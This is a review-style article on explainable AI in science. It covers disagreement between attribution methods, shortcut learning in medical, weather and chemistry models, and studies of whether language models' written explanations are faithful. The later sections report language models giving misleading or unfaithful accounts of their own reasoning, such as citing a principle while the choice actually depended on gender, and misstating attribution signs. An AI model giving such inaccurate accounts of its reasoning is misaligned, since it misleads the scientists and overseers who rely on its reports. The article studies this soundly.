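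"The same prediction" here means only that both models chose the same class. One may have been 51% sure and the other 99%, and SHAP usually explains that underlying score. Thackshanaramana B also proves that the gap between tree-based and linear models persists with unlimited data if the effect of one feature depends on another. The theorem doesn't cover types of model that can represent the same functions, so it shouldn't apply to comparisons between large tree ensembles and neural networks. The type of model also isn't the only cause of differing explanations, since all three models in the example with two fragments are linear.

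In *Diverse Explanations From Data-Driven and Domain-Driven Perspectives in the Physical Sciences*, Li, Wang and Barnard (2024) trained a random forest, XGBoost (another tree-based model) and a neural network to predict the surface roughness of metal nanoparticles. The models accounted for 74%, 74% and 75% of the variation in roughness. The two tree-based models ranked the features similarly, but the neural network's ranking was notably different. SHAP, integrated gradients and permutation importance identified some of the same features as important to the neural network, but differed on others.

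Their other cases are weaker evidence for the Rashomon effect. Four models of compounds that block the enzyme BACE-1 had similar accuracies of 77% to 82%. According to LIME, one fragment of a molecule raised the score in some models and lowered it in others. But only two of the four classified this molecule correctly, so one would expect the models' explanations to differ.

In a model of how strongly alloys and other materials resist compression, iridium and platinum mattered most as single elements, while potassium and chlorine became important in pairs with other elements. These results are consistent because an element can have a small effect by itself and a large one in combination. A materials scientist who reads only a list of single elements could therefore overlook potassium.

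### Is disagreement a problem, and is agreement reassuring?

Sarpong and Commey argue that scientists can learn from a disagreement between methods only if the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and fill in missing features in the same way, and they recommend checking these settings before drawing any conclusion. Methods with different settings should be expected to disagree. The groups of gradient methods in the experiments by Krishna and colleagues support this view, as does the work on the Lorenz system, where each family of methods matched the reference computed with its own formula.

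This accounts for much of the disagreement between methods, but not for the results of Roth and Bajorath, who asked the same question about four models and got different answers. Scientists also still have to decide which score suits their purpose.

Disagreement between explanation methods may also come from inaccurate models. In *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, Khasanova and Tetko (2026) trained a neural network to recognise functional groups, which are standard groups of atoms such as alcohols. The network was very accurate, and all five explanation methods highlighted the correct atoms. On a test for chemicals that cause mutations, the methods also picked out fragments that chemists already suspect of causing them. The researchers then deliberately put wrong labels into the training data. As accuracy fell, the methods gradually agreed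 less, and their agreement dropped sharply at an accuracy of around 0.65.

Checking accuracy first is therefore sensible, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement, as the nearly perfect models of Lamens and Bajorath show. The tasks may explain the difference. Only an alcohol group makes a molecule an alcohol, so an accurate model almost has to use it, whereas a model that separates active compounds from random ones can use any of the many fragments that the active compounds share. The five methods that Khasanova and Tetko compared are also related. Integrated gradients, occlusion and their version of SHAP all measured attributions from a baseline of zero, which makes agreement more likely.

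*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way for developers to adjust, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. A model trained to reduce this disagreement may be simpler, which would make the methods' results differ less. But its explanations would agree just as well if it had learned a spurious pattern.

### Averages and combined rankings

When a model chooses arbitrarily between interchangeable features, researchers can train many models and average their attributions. Suppose half the models use only the first of two fragments, with attributions of (2, 0), and the other half use only the second, with attributions of (0, 2). The average, (1, 1), describes none of the models, but it correctly shows a chemist that the data give no reason to prefer either fragment.

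*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) provides some mathematical support for this, arguing that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. It proposes a method called DASH, which takes the unweighted average of attributions over independently trained models, so that interchangeable features receive equal scores. No other method with this property orders the remaining features more reliably using the same number of models.

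"Right" here refers to the attributions that one would get by averaging over endless training runs, which may differ from the truth about the molecules. For M independent models,

expected squared error = variance / M + bias²

If the variance is 4 and the bias is 1, a single model has an expected squared error of 5, and an average of 25 models has 1.16. Training more models never brings the error below 1. If every model has learned the same spurious pattern, averaging makes the wrong explanation look more certain. Averaging can also hide useful disagreement, such as when half of the models treat a fragment as harmful. Reporting the spread alongside the average shows such disagreement.

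Combining several methods is harder to justify, because they may not estimate the same quantity. *Comparative Analysis of Model-Agnostic Explanation Methods in Materials Science* (Przybyłowska, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on molecular fingerprints and found that their feature rankings differed greatly. SHAP did very well, while counterfactuals designed for chemistry often missed important features. The researchers then combined the rankings by averaging each feature's positions and, separately, by *robust rank aggregation*, which looks for features that rank near the top more often than expected by chance.

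Average rank and robust rank aggregation can order features differently. Suppose six methods rank 100 features, placing feature A at 2, 3, 4, 5, 60 and 90, and feature B at 20, 22, 25, 28, 30 and 30. B has the better average, 25.8 against 27.3. But robust rank aggregation places A higher, because A's high ranks are less likely to occur by chance. If the rankings were random, the chance of at least four methods placing A in the top 5 would be about 1 in 12,000, while the chance of all six placing B in the top 30 would be about 1 in 1,400. A's two low ranks have little effect on the result.

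Przybyłowska and colleagues found that robust rank aggregation in particular can give a "well-balanced compromise". This is modest support, since a compromise between a good method and a poor one may be worse than the good one alone. Robust rank aggregation also treats the methods as independent. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to altered inputs, so if those inputs are unrealistic, both may make the same mistake, and the aggregation would count it as two separate confirmations.

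*GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the data where explanations agree, rather than forcing a single explanation on all the data. It traces disagreement to how methods fill in missing features and how they handle features that act together. For the function x₁x₂ + x₁, the methods differ on how to divide the product term between x₁ and x₂. Where x₂ is always close to 3, the function is nearly 4x₁, so the explanations differ little. A scientist could use the explanation within that region, but would learn almost nothing about x₂ from it.

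Li and colleagues suggest collecting many well-performing models and then searching for those that best match scientists' expectations and knowledge of the field. Examining many models is a good way to find out which conclusions depend on an arbitrary choice, but selecting a model because it meets expectations is much riskier. If the Rashomon set contains one model in which a fragment helps and another in which it harms, two chemists with opposite theories about the fragment could each find an accurate model that appears to confirm their theory.

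## Do explanations reveal when a model is right for the wrong reason?

An accurate model may rely on a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't part of the phenomenon being studied. If most X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital, for example, a model can learn to recognise that hospital's label instead of the disease. Researchers call this the *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse in early-1900s Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that Hans was reacting to the questioner's small, unintended movements and usually got the answer wrong when the questioner didn't know it.

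Explanations have helped to expose shortcuts in several scientific models, though the researchers always had something else to go on as well.

### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that their models could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way to see what they learned. The 408 positive images came from scientific papers and various websites, while more than 112,000 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources also predicted the diagnosis.

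The models did very well on new images from the original sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, which was the first sign of a problem. (If performance is measured as AUC above the 0.5 expected from guessing, a perfect score of 1 would fall to 0.75.) Performance can also drop when the model isn't at fault, for example because some patients' infections don't show on an X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The performance gap remained, and simpler models had it too.

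They then computed saliency maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. A second kind of network learned to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and it changed the lungs but also added or removed markers. Because that network learned from the images and not from the classifiers, its changes show which shortcuts were available. The classifiers reliably changed their predictions for the altered images, which suggests that they used many of the features the network had changed.

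The most direct evidence came from editing the X-rays by hand. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised the negative image's odds more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more.

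DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of the disease. This is plausible but not measured, because they don't know how much of the performance that remained in Spain also came from shortcuts. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, went further, reporting that the models ignored clinically significant signs. That seems too strong, because the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs.

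### Remembered molecules and the wrong kind of fog

In drug research, *graph neural networks* predict how strongly a small molecule, the *ligand*, binds to a protein. They represent atoms as points and the bonds or contacts between them as connections. Binding strength depends on how the two molecules fit together, but a network might predict it accurately just by memorizing which ligands tend to bind strongly.

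Researchers already suspected this when Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023) examined six such networks in *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*. They used two explanation methods to find the 25 connections that mattered most to each prediction. According to EdgeSHAPer, which estimates Shapley values for connections, 60% to 70% of these were within the ligand in five of the networks. Only 7% to 16% were within the protein, and the rest were between the two. Mastropietro and colleagues conclude that the networks memorise ligands but not proteins, and that some networks rely more on protein–ligand contacts when binding is strong.

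The second conclusion depends partly on the method. For one network, the share of contacts was 20% for weak binding and 22% for strong binding with EdgeSHAPer, but 25% and 53% with GNNExplainer. Both methods showed that the sixth network, GC-GNN, relied more on contacts as binding got stronger, but its average error was larger than that of three of the others. An ordinary accuracy score would therefore not have shown which network had learned the most about binding.

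A large share for the ligand also means little unless we know its share of all the connections, because a random choice of 25 would give it about that share. Training a network on the ligands alone and measuring how much accuracy it loses would be a more direct test.

The weather model FogNet uses 384 weather maps to predict, a day ahead, whether visibility at an airport on the Texas coast will fall below 6,400 metres. It outperformed the operational forecasting system but did poorly on *radiation fog*, which forms when the ground cools at night. Most of the fog in its data was *advection fog*, which forms when moist air moves over cooler water.

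Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, used a version of SHAP to look for the reason. The difference between air and sea temperature had the largest attributions, and the pattern just offshore was similar for false alarms and for correctly predicted advection fog. They speculate that FogNet uses what it learned about advection fog to predict every kind of fog. To form this hypothesis, they also needed a breakdown of FogNet's accuracy by type of fog and a forecaster's knowledge of what each type looks like. They describe the pattern as air slightly warmer than the water, but according to the caption, the maps show attributions, and a positive attribution doesn't mean that the temperature difference was positive.

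Krell and colleagues also use the explanations to argue that FogNet is trustworthy. In 20 of 24 maps, the feature pushed FogNet towards the prediction it made, and they count this as helpful. But SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so the largest ones will mostly point towards the prediction even when the prediction is wrong. A model that relied entirely on shortcuts could therefore pass this test.

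The importance scores also depended on how the researchers grouped the features. Temperature and humidity at various heights had almost no importance when the researchers shuffled small patches of single maps, but considerable importance when they shuffled all the temperature and humidity maps together. The second result makes physical sense, because fog depends on how temperature changes with height. Someone who looked only at the results for small patches might have concluded that FogNet ignored that change.

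### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many scientists now build on *foundation models*, large networks that learn from data without labels for any particular task. A shortcut in one can spread to every model built on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined PubMedCLIP, which learned from medical images and their captions. The researchers used it to build a COVID-19 classifier that was 88.6% accurate, with the positive and negative classes weighted equally.

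The negative images came from two sources. The classifier correctly labelled all the ones from the US National Institutes of Health, but it wrongly found COVID-19 in 40% of those from a mixed online collection. The test set had only 25 negative images from that collection, so it made about ten mistakes.

To find the cause, the researchers explained why PubMedCLIP considers two X-rays similar. It turns each image x into a list of numbers Φ(x), and the similarity is

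similarity = Σₖ Φₖ(x) × Φₖ(x′)

Their method, BiLRP, applies layer-wise relevance propagation to both factors in each product to divide the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image. In two pairs of positive X-rays, most of the similarity came from writing on both images. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that BiLRP, unlike a comparison of accuracy by source, doesn't require knowing where the images came from. A person still has to look at the pairs and recognise that the writing is irrelevant.

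They also studied a simple model that finds defects in manufactured products by comparing each photograph with photographs of flawless ones. An ordinary saliency map mostly marked the defects, with some relevance scattered over the background. When they also divided the relevance by level of detail, they found that the background relevance came mainly from very fine detail. This suggested that the model would be sensitive to how the software shrinks the photographs. With a shrinking method that produces smoother images, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the image quality had improved.

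Slightly blurring the input fixed most of the problem. The F1 score, which had fallen from 0.92 to 0.80 with the smoother images, rose to 0.93. This is better evidence than a convincing map, because the explanation led to a correct prediction about the model and a successful repair. But the researchers first had to think of looking at levels of detail.

Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show that Clever Hans effects are widespread in unsupervised learning. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found at least some cases in every anomaly detector it examined.

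### Looking for a shortcut nobody has mentioned

In most of these cases, the researchers knew something was wrong or suspected what it might be. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested how well explanations work without such a hint.

They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the training images for one class, they added a hospital tag, added a pattern of stripes, or blurred the background. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes:

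shortcut score = share of these images that the model moves to the shortcut's class

Models that scored above 0.85 counted as shortcut models, and those below 0.1 for every shortcut and class counted as normal.

They then compared saliency maps from four methods, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For hand X-rays with the tag, a shortcut model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against a perfect map that marked only the tag. But the normal model's maps for tagged images also scored 0.46 to 0.61, although it didn't use the tag. A map that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on the tag.

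Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a shortcut model's maps would not look suspicious on X-rays without the tag. The similarity between the shortcut model's maps and the normal model's maps supports this for guided backpropagation (0.75), but less clearly for the other three methods (0.35 to 0.39). The researchers' rule of thumb treats scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so these maps did differ. In practice, however, a user has only one model and no normal maps to compare its maps with.

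None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it. A saliency map can mark the background as important, but it can't show that the blur is what matters.

TCAV, which tests a network for concepts chosen by the user, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. If they tested only for anatomical concepts such as the wrist, the scores did not reveal a shortcut. TCAV also raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps.

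Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
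|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore consider all three kinds of explanation ineffective when the shortcut is unknown. The ratings are slightly more encouraging, because even in the uninformed group, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the shortcut model's median rating from 4 to 3, while the normal model's stayed at 4. These participants became more hesitant, which might be enough to prompt a closer look. The study doesn't show whether clinicians could resist a biased diagnostic model.

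A response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare very different kinds of explanation on this task. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, a person still has to notice it.

### When a saliency map misses the disease

A radiologist who sees a map highlight the wrong part of an X-ray may suspect a shortcut, but the map could simply be imprecise. Saporta, Gui and colleagues measured this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists did the same to provide a human benchmark. The researchers compared both the benchmark and seven saliency methods with the first two radiologists' outlines:

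overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one

A method that marks the whole abnormality plus an equally large area around it scores 0.5. The study also recorded the *hit rate*, which is how often the most important point on the map falls inside the correct outline.

The best method overall was *Grad-CAM*, which uses the activations Aₖ in a late layer of an image network:

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ)

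Each weight wₖ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to Aₖ. The layer that produces Aₖ usually divides the image into a coarse grid, so the enlarged map is blurry.

On average, Grad-CAM's overlap was 26.6% lower than the human benchmark, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where the overlap was 76.2% lower, and generally performed poorly on small or irregular shapes. There were exceptions, such as consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), where its overlap was 56.1% higher than the benchmark. These comparisons include only abnormalities that the model had correctly detected.

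The results for tubes, pacemakers and other devices show why such errors are hard to interpret. The model detected these devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the point Grad-CAM marked as most important was on the device only 36% of the time. The model may have recognised these patients by something else in the image, or Grad-CAM may be too coarse for a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether the model or the method is responsible.

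Lanfredi (2022), in *Comparing Radiologists' Gaze and Saliency Maps Generated by Interpretability Methods*, reports a better result from eye-tracking data on five radiologists. By one measure, the saliency maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did. This makes the maps plausible, but not necessarily faithful to how the model reached its prediction.

### Testing on data from another source

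Testing a model on data from another source is often simpler, because it requires no explanation method and no judgement about what a saliency map shows. This was enough to show that the COVID-19 models weren't ready for use in other hospitals. The saliency maps helped show what the models had learned instead, which the test couldn't do.

An external test can also miss a shortcut that works in both places. Suppose that at two hospitals, men make up 60% of the patients with COVID-19 and 40% of the other patients. A model that predicts COVID-19 for every man and no women will correctly classify 60% of each group at both hospitals, so its accuracy won't drop. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back. They therefore argue that external testing alone isn't enough.

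Good results at new locations don't prove that an explanation is right either. *Geographic Transferability of Machine Learning Models for Short-Term Airport Fog Forecasting* (2025) evaluates a different model with a similar name, FOG-Net, at four airports, where its AUC was between 0.92 and 0.97. This is good evidence that the model doesn't depend only on the quirks of one location. The study also includes a diagram of the model's "Learned Causal Flow", reconstructed from SHAP values, but neither those values nor the AUC can show that the relationships in the diagram are causal.

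Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* recommends this because collecting more data doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each respond to one property, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a classifier can separate positive X-rays from negative ones, a model could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both available as shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Like TCAV, this approach finds only the shortcuts that somebody has thought to test for.

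## Can language models explain predictions to scientists in words?

Reading a saliency map or a table of Shapley values takes some training, so researchers have begun to use language models to write explanations in ordinary sentences. A language model can explain its own answer, describe another model's attribution scores, or run experiments on another model and report the results. All three kinds of explanation are usually fluent, whether or not they are faithful.

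### When a model explains its own answer

Suppose a language model reads a patient's description, predicts heart disease, and gives age and chest pain as its reasons. The model generates these reasons the same way it generates any other text, so they may have little to do with what produced the prediction. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) checked such explanations with a simulation test.

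They took 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answered the questions and explained their answers. Five language models served as observers. Each saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the observers' errors that the explanations removed:

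normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across all 18 models. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The explanations helped most for diabetes (a gain of 43%) and least for moral dilemmas (6%).

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

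Explanations of the same answer from a different family of models were nearly as useful as a model's own. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models. The difference was smaller in the other families. So roughly nine tenths of the gain comes from information that another capable model can supply by giving sensible reasons for the answer. Mayne and colleagues attribute the rest to knowledge a model has about itself that other models lack.

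Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of such knowledge in a different test. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Each model predicted its own answers no better than the other model predicted them after training on the same data.

People seem to benefit less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer yes-or-no questions. With explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some volunteers changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a convincing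 detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

A language model's self-explanations also apply only to its own answers. If a meteorologist asks a chatbot why a separate neural network predicted a storm, the chatbot's answer is only a guess based on general information about storms, unless it has some information about the network.

### Putting attribution scores into words

One way to supply that information is to give the language model a table of attributions. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) did this for 100 random forest predictions on subjects such as exam results, credit and strokes. The language model had to describe the four features with the largest SHAP values, and the researchers checked whether it got each feature's rank, sign and value right.

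The starting texts were deliberately taken from the worst of four runs by a DeepSeek model. About 30 of the 100 texts contained at least one error. In a text about a student, the model gave the student's value for going out as 5 instead of 4, swapped the ranks of two features, and reversed the sign of weekend drinking's contribution to the prediction.

Most of these errors were easy to fix. A language model extracted the ranks, signs and values from each text, a simple program compared them with the table, and the language model then revised the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. More detailed instructions for correcting the errors didn't help and left 8 or 9 texts with errors at the end. When He and Martens added a step to make the writing flow better, the ranks became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

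"Faithful" here means faithful to the SHAP table, which He and Martens assume is faithful to the model. If the table is misleading, an accurate description of it will also mislead. In the earlier college example, a language model that reported the SHAP table correctly would tell the reader that honours status made no difference.

Errors that make an explanation more believable are particularly harmful in science. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns that language models may reverse the sign of a SHAP value that seems counterintuitive, or mention personal attributes that the predictive model never received. Suppose a predictive model has learned that a chemical group thought to reduce a drug's activity actually increases it. This could be a discovery or a fault in the model, and a chemist would miss it if the language model reversed the sign.

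Fluent text scores well on plausibility. *NEURON* (2026) describes a system for clinical predictions whose written explanations scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP output. For helping a reader make sense of the prediction, the written explanations scored 0.793 and the SHAP output scored 0.270. The texts covered 94% of the total SHAP attribution, which suggests they omitted little but doesn't show that they described every effect correctly.

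### What scientists thought of the texts

Few studies have asked working scientists to read a language model's explanations. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had 12 readers, all crop scientists with doctorates. The researchers trained a random forest to predict rice yields from 66 observations of 28 fields on a Japanese farm. They gave a plot of its SHAP values to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote advice for farmers. Claude then revised the advice ten times, each time writing code for further analyses and using the results.

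The crop scientists rated all 11 versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, without knowing which version was which. The average rating rose from 3.68 for the first version to 4.91 after three revisions, then fell to 2.64 after ten. The early revisions made the advice more specific, for example by replacing a recommendation about shallow flooding with a water depth of 3–5 cm during cool periods. Later versions were longer and more abstract.

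Ratings for how well the advice considered costs generally kept rising, although the data contained no economic information. The scientists were rating only whether the advice addressed costs, not whether the figures were right, so they weren't necessarily fooled. Language models that rated the same texts gave scores 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the scientists did. Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, was the worst of the 14 models at identifying the versions the scientists liked best.

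Experts had already assessed this combination of methods in a chemistry study, although Yamaguchi and colleagues say that no earlier study had done this. The chemistry study, *Extracting human interpretable structure-property relationships in chemistry* (2023), introduced XpertAI, which combines attributions with passages from the scientific literature. Experts rated XpertAI's texts, ChatGPT's texts and a SHAP plot for accuracy and ease of understanding. According to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, XpertAI's scientific justifications were specific to the data, while ChatGPT's were about as accurate but often too broad.

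Adding literature to an explanation gives chemists a possible mechanism to consider, but it also makes the explanation harder to evaluate, because any agreement with known chemistry may come from the papers rather than from the model.

Both studies measured whether scientists found the explanations useful or credible, not whether the explanations were faithful to the model. No study seems to have tested whether working scientists can predict what the model will do after reading such explanations.

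### Agents that test their own explanations

An AI agent can check a claim about a model by changing the input and running the model again. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into a method called FAX. The agent first drafts an explanation from SHAP and other tools, then splits it into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones. Suppose the draft gives a need for iron as the reason for a decision to make a pickaxe. The agent can remove the iron from the scene and see whether the decision changes. It keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or qualifies those it can't settle.

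The researchers tested FAX on three models that play Crafter, a game about survival and gathering resources. One model looked for diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. The 41 scenarios each combined a model, a situation and a question:

- 10 asked why the model made a decision.
- 11 asked what it would do if something were different.
- 10 asked what would have to change for it to act differently.
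- 10 asked about its future plans.

The researchers scored each explanation by having a language model derive five predictions from it. Each prediction stated what the game-playing model would do if the situation changed in a particular way. The researchers made each change, ran the game-playing model and counted how many predictions were correct.

| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
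| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Agent with tools but no testing | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Agent that reconsiders its draft without testing it | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Turning the tools' output into prose made it far more fluent but no more faithful. Asking the agent to reconsider its draft didn't improve faithfulness either. Only testing the claims improved it substantially, and this used about 2.6 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as the same agent without testing.

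FAX's score of 0.46 means that 46% of the predictions another language model derived from its explanations were correct, not that 46% of the statements in them were true. An explanation might correctly state that the model avoids monsters, but the evaluator could still predict a step to the left when the model steps back. A false statement can also lead to a correct prediction by luck. Because the predictions come from the explanation, one that makes a few simple claims may get an easier test than one that describes a broad strategy. Kim and colleagues therefore use the score only to compare methods.

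FAX also has an advantage in this comparison because it tests claims by editing the situation, as the evaluation does. The study had no human readers, and it didn't give the other agents the same number of extra runs of the model.

The researchers found that ordinary tables of data are a poor test of faithfulness. On three well-known datasets, including one on diabetes, a language model without any tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70, because the language model could predict what a sensible classifier would do. After the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, the language model's score fell (to 0.60 in the paper's results table, but 0.68 in its text), while FAX's stayed about the same. An explanation based on textbook knowledge can therefore look faithful as long as the classifier's behavior matches that knowledge.

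Karvonen and colleagues used a similar approach to investigate unexpected behaviour in language models. Their agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, at a cost of about $1–2. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers produced by a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. The agent concluded that the original names had caused the error.

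Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured results rather than the agent's written explanations, many of which probably miss or misstate a cause. This would be a good rule for scientists too, because they can check a list of changed inputs and outputs more easily than a summary of them. When the researchers trained models to write such explanations of their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

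The researchers also gave an agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. None helped the agent predict which changes to a prompt would affect the model's behaviour. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

### Does an explanation improve a forecast?

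Scientists also explain why they expect an experiment to work. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, measure how much such an explanation helps to forecast the result. A language model makes separate forecasts of the same experiment from a description alone, from the description plus its explanation, and from the description plus an explanation borrowed from another case. Predictive credit requires the matching explanation to do better on both comparisons:

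gain over description = error with description alone − error with matching explanation

gain over borrowed explanation = error with borrowed explanation − error with matching explanation

If the average error is 4 with no explanation, 3 with the explanation for that case, and 3 with an explanation written for another case, the gain is 1 over no explanation and 0 over the other explanation. The explanation helped, but only as much as the one written for another case.

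The researchers applied this to 336 computer experiments in which they changed how a machine-learning model was trained. In 72 of them, the model predicted the results of toxicity tests, and a typical change was to describe molecules by larger fragments. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the explanations and forecast how much each change would raise or lower the model's AUC.

| Information given to the forecaster | Average error | Difference between repeated forecasts |
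|---|---|---|
| Description alone | 0.0206 | 0.0100 |
| With matching explanation | 0.0204 | 0.0036 |
| With borrowed explanation | 0.0202 | 0.0041 |

With either explanation, repeated forecasts agreed much more closely but were not noticeably more accurate, so their agreement was not a sign of reliability. When a different DeepSeek model made the forecasts, the matching explanation increased the average error from 0.0182 to 0.0202.

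Ning and colleagues did not confirm that the explanations helped with prediction across the 336 cases. One result was partly an exception: matching explanations did better than borrowed ones on one measure, but not clearly better than the description alone.

Some comparisons were weak tests. In the toxicity cases, the borrowed explanation came from the same experiment run with different random numbers, so it often fitted almost as well. In another 144 cases, the procedure for extracting claims from the explanations left more than half the forms empty. The researchers later repeated the forecasts with the full text and still found no clear gain in accuracy.

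The forecaster could use good information when it had some. In 40 additional cases, the researchers wrote notes that revealed the type of mathematical relationship in the data. A true note reduced the average error from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points, and a false one raised it to 8.2. These notes contained facts that were missing from the description, whereas DeepSeek had to write its explanations from much the same information as the forecaster received, so it may have had nothing useful to add. A biologist who knows something about a planned laboratory experiment that isn't in its description might write a more useful explanation, but the study didn't test this.

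## Do explanations help experts make better judgements?

Researchers rarely test explanations on the people who are supposed to use them. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Ashley Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of research papers. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these also had a phrase such as "human experiment", "user evaluation" or "end-user feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253 and found that 16 were off topic, 109 had no evaluation with people, and 128 (0.7% of the 18,254) had one.

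The true share is almost certainly higher, because the list of phrases leaves out "user study", probably the most common name for such an experiment. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one paper in five included an evaluation with users. Few of those users were experts doing their own jobs. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) put the share of evaluations with real users and real tasks at about 5%.

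Many of the 128 evaluations were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many participants they had, several relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students or only asked people whether they found the method explainable.

Suh and colleagues concede that papers on scientific discovery may not need a user study, since experts can check the discovered principle directly. That is reasonable once there is a principle to check, but before then a scientist must decide whether to trust the model and which experiment to run next, and an explanation can make those decisions better or worse.

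### Feeling informed, relying on a model and deciding better

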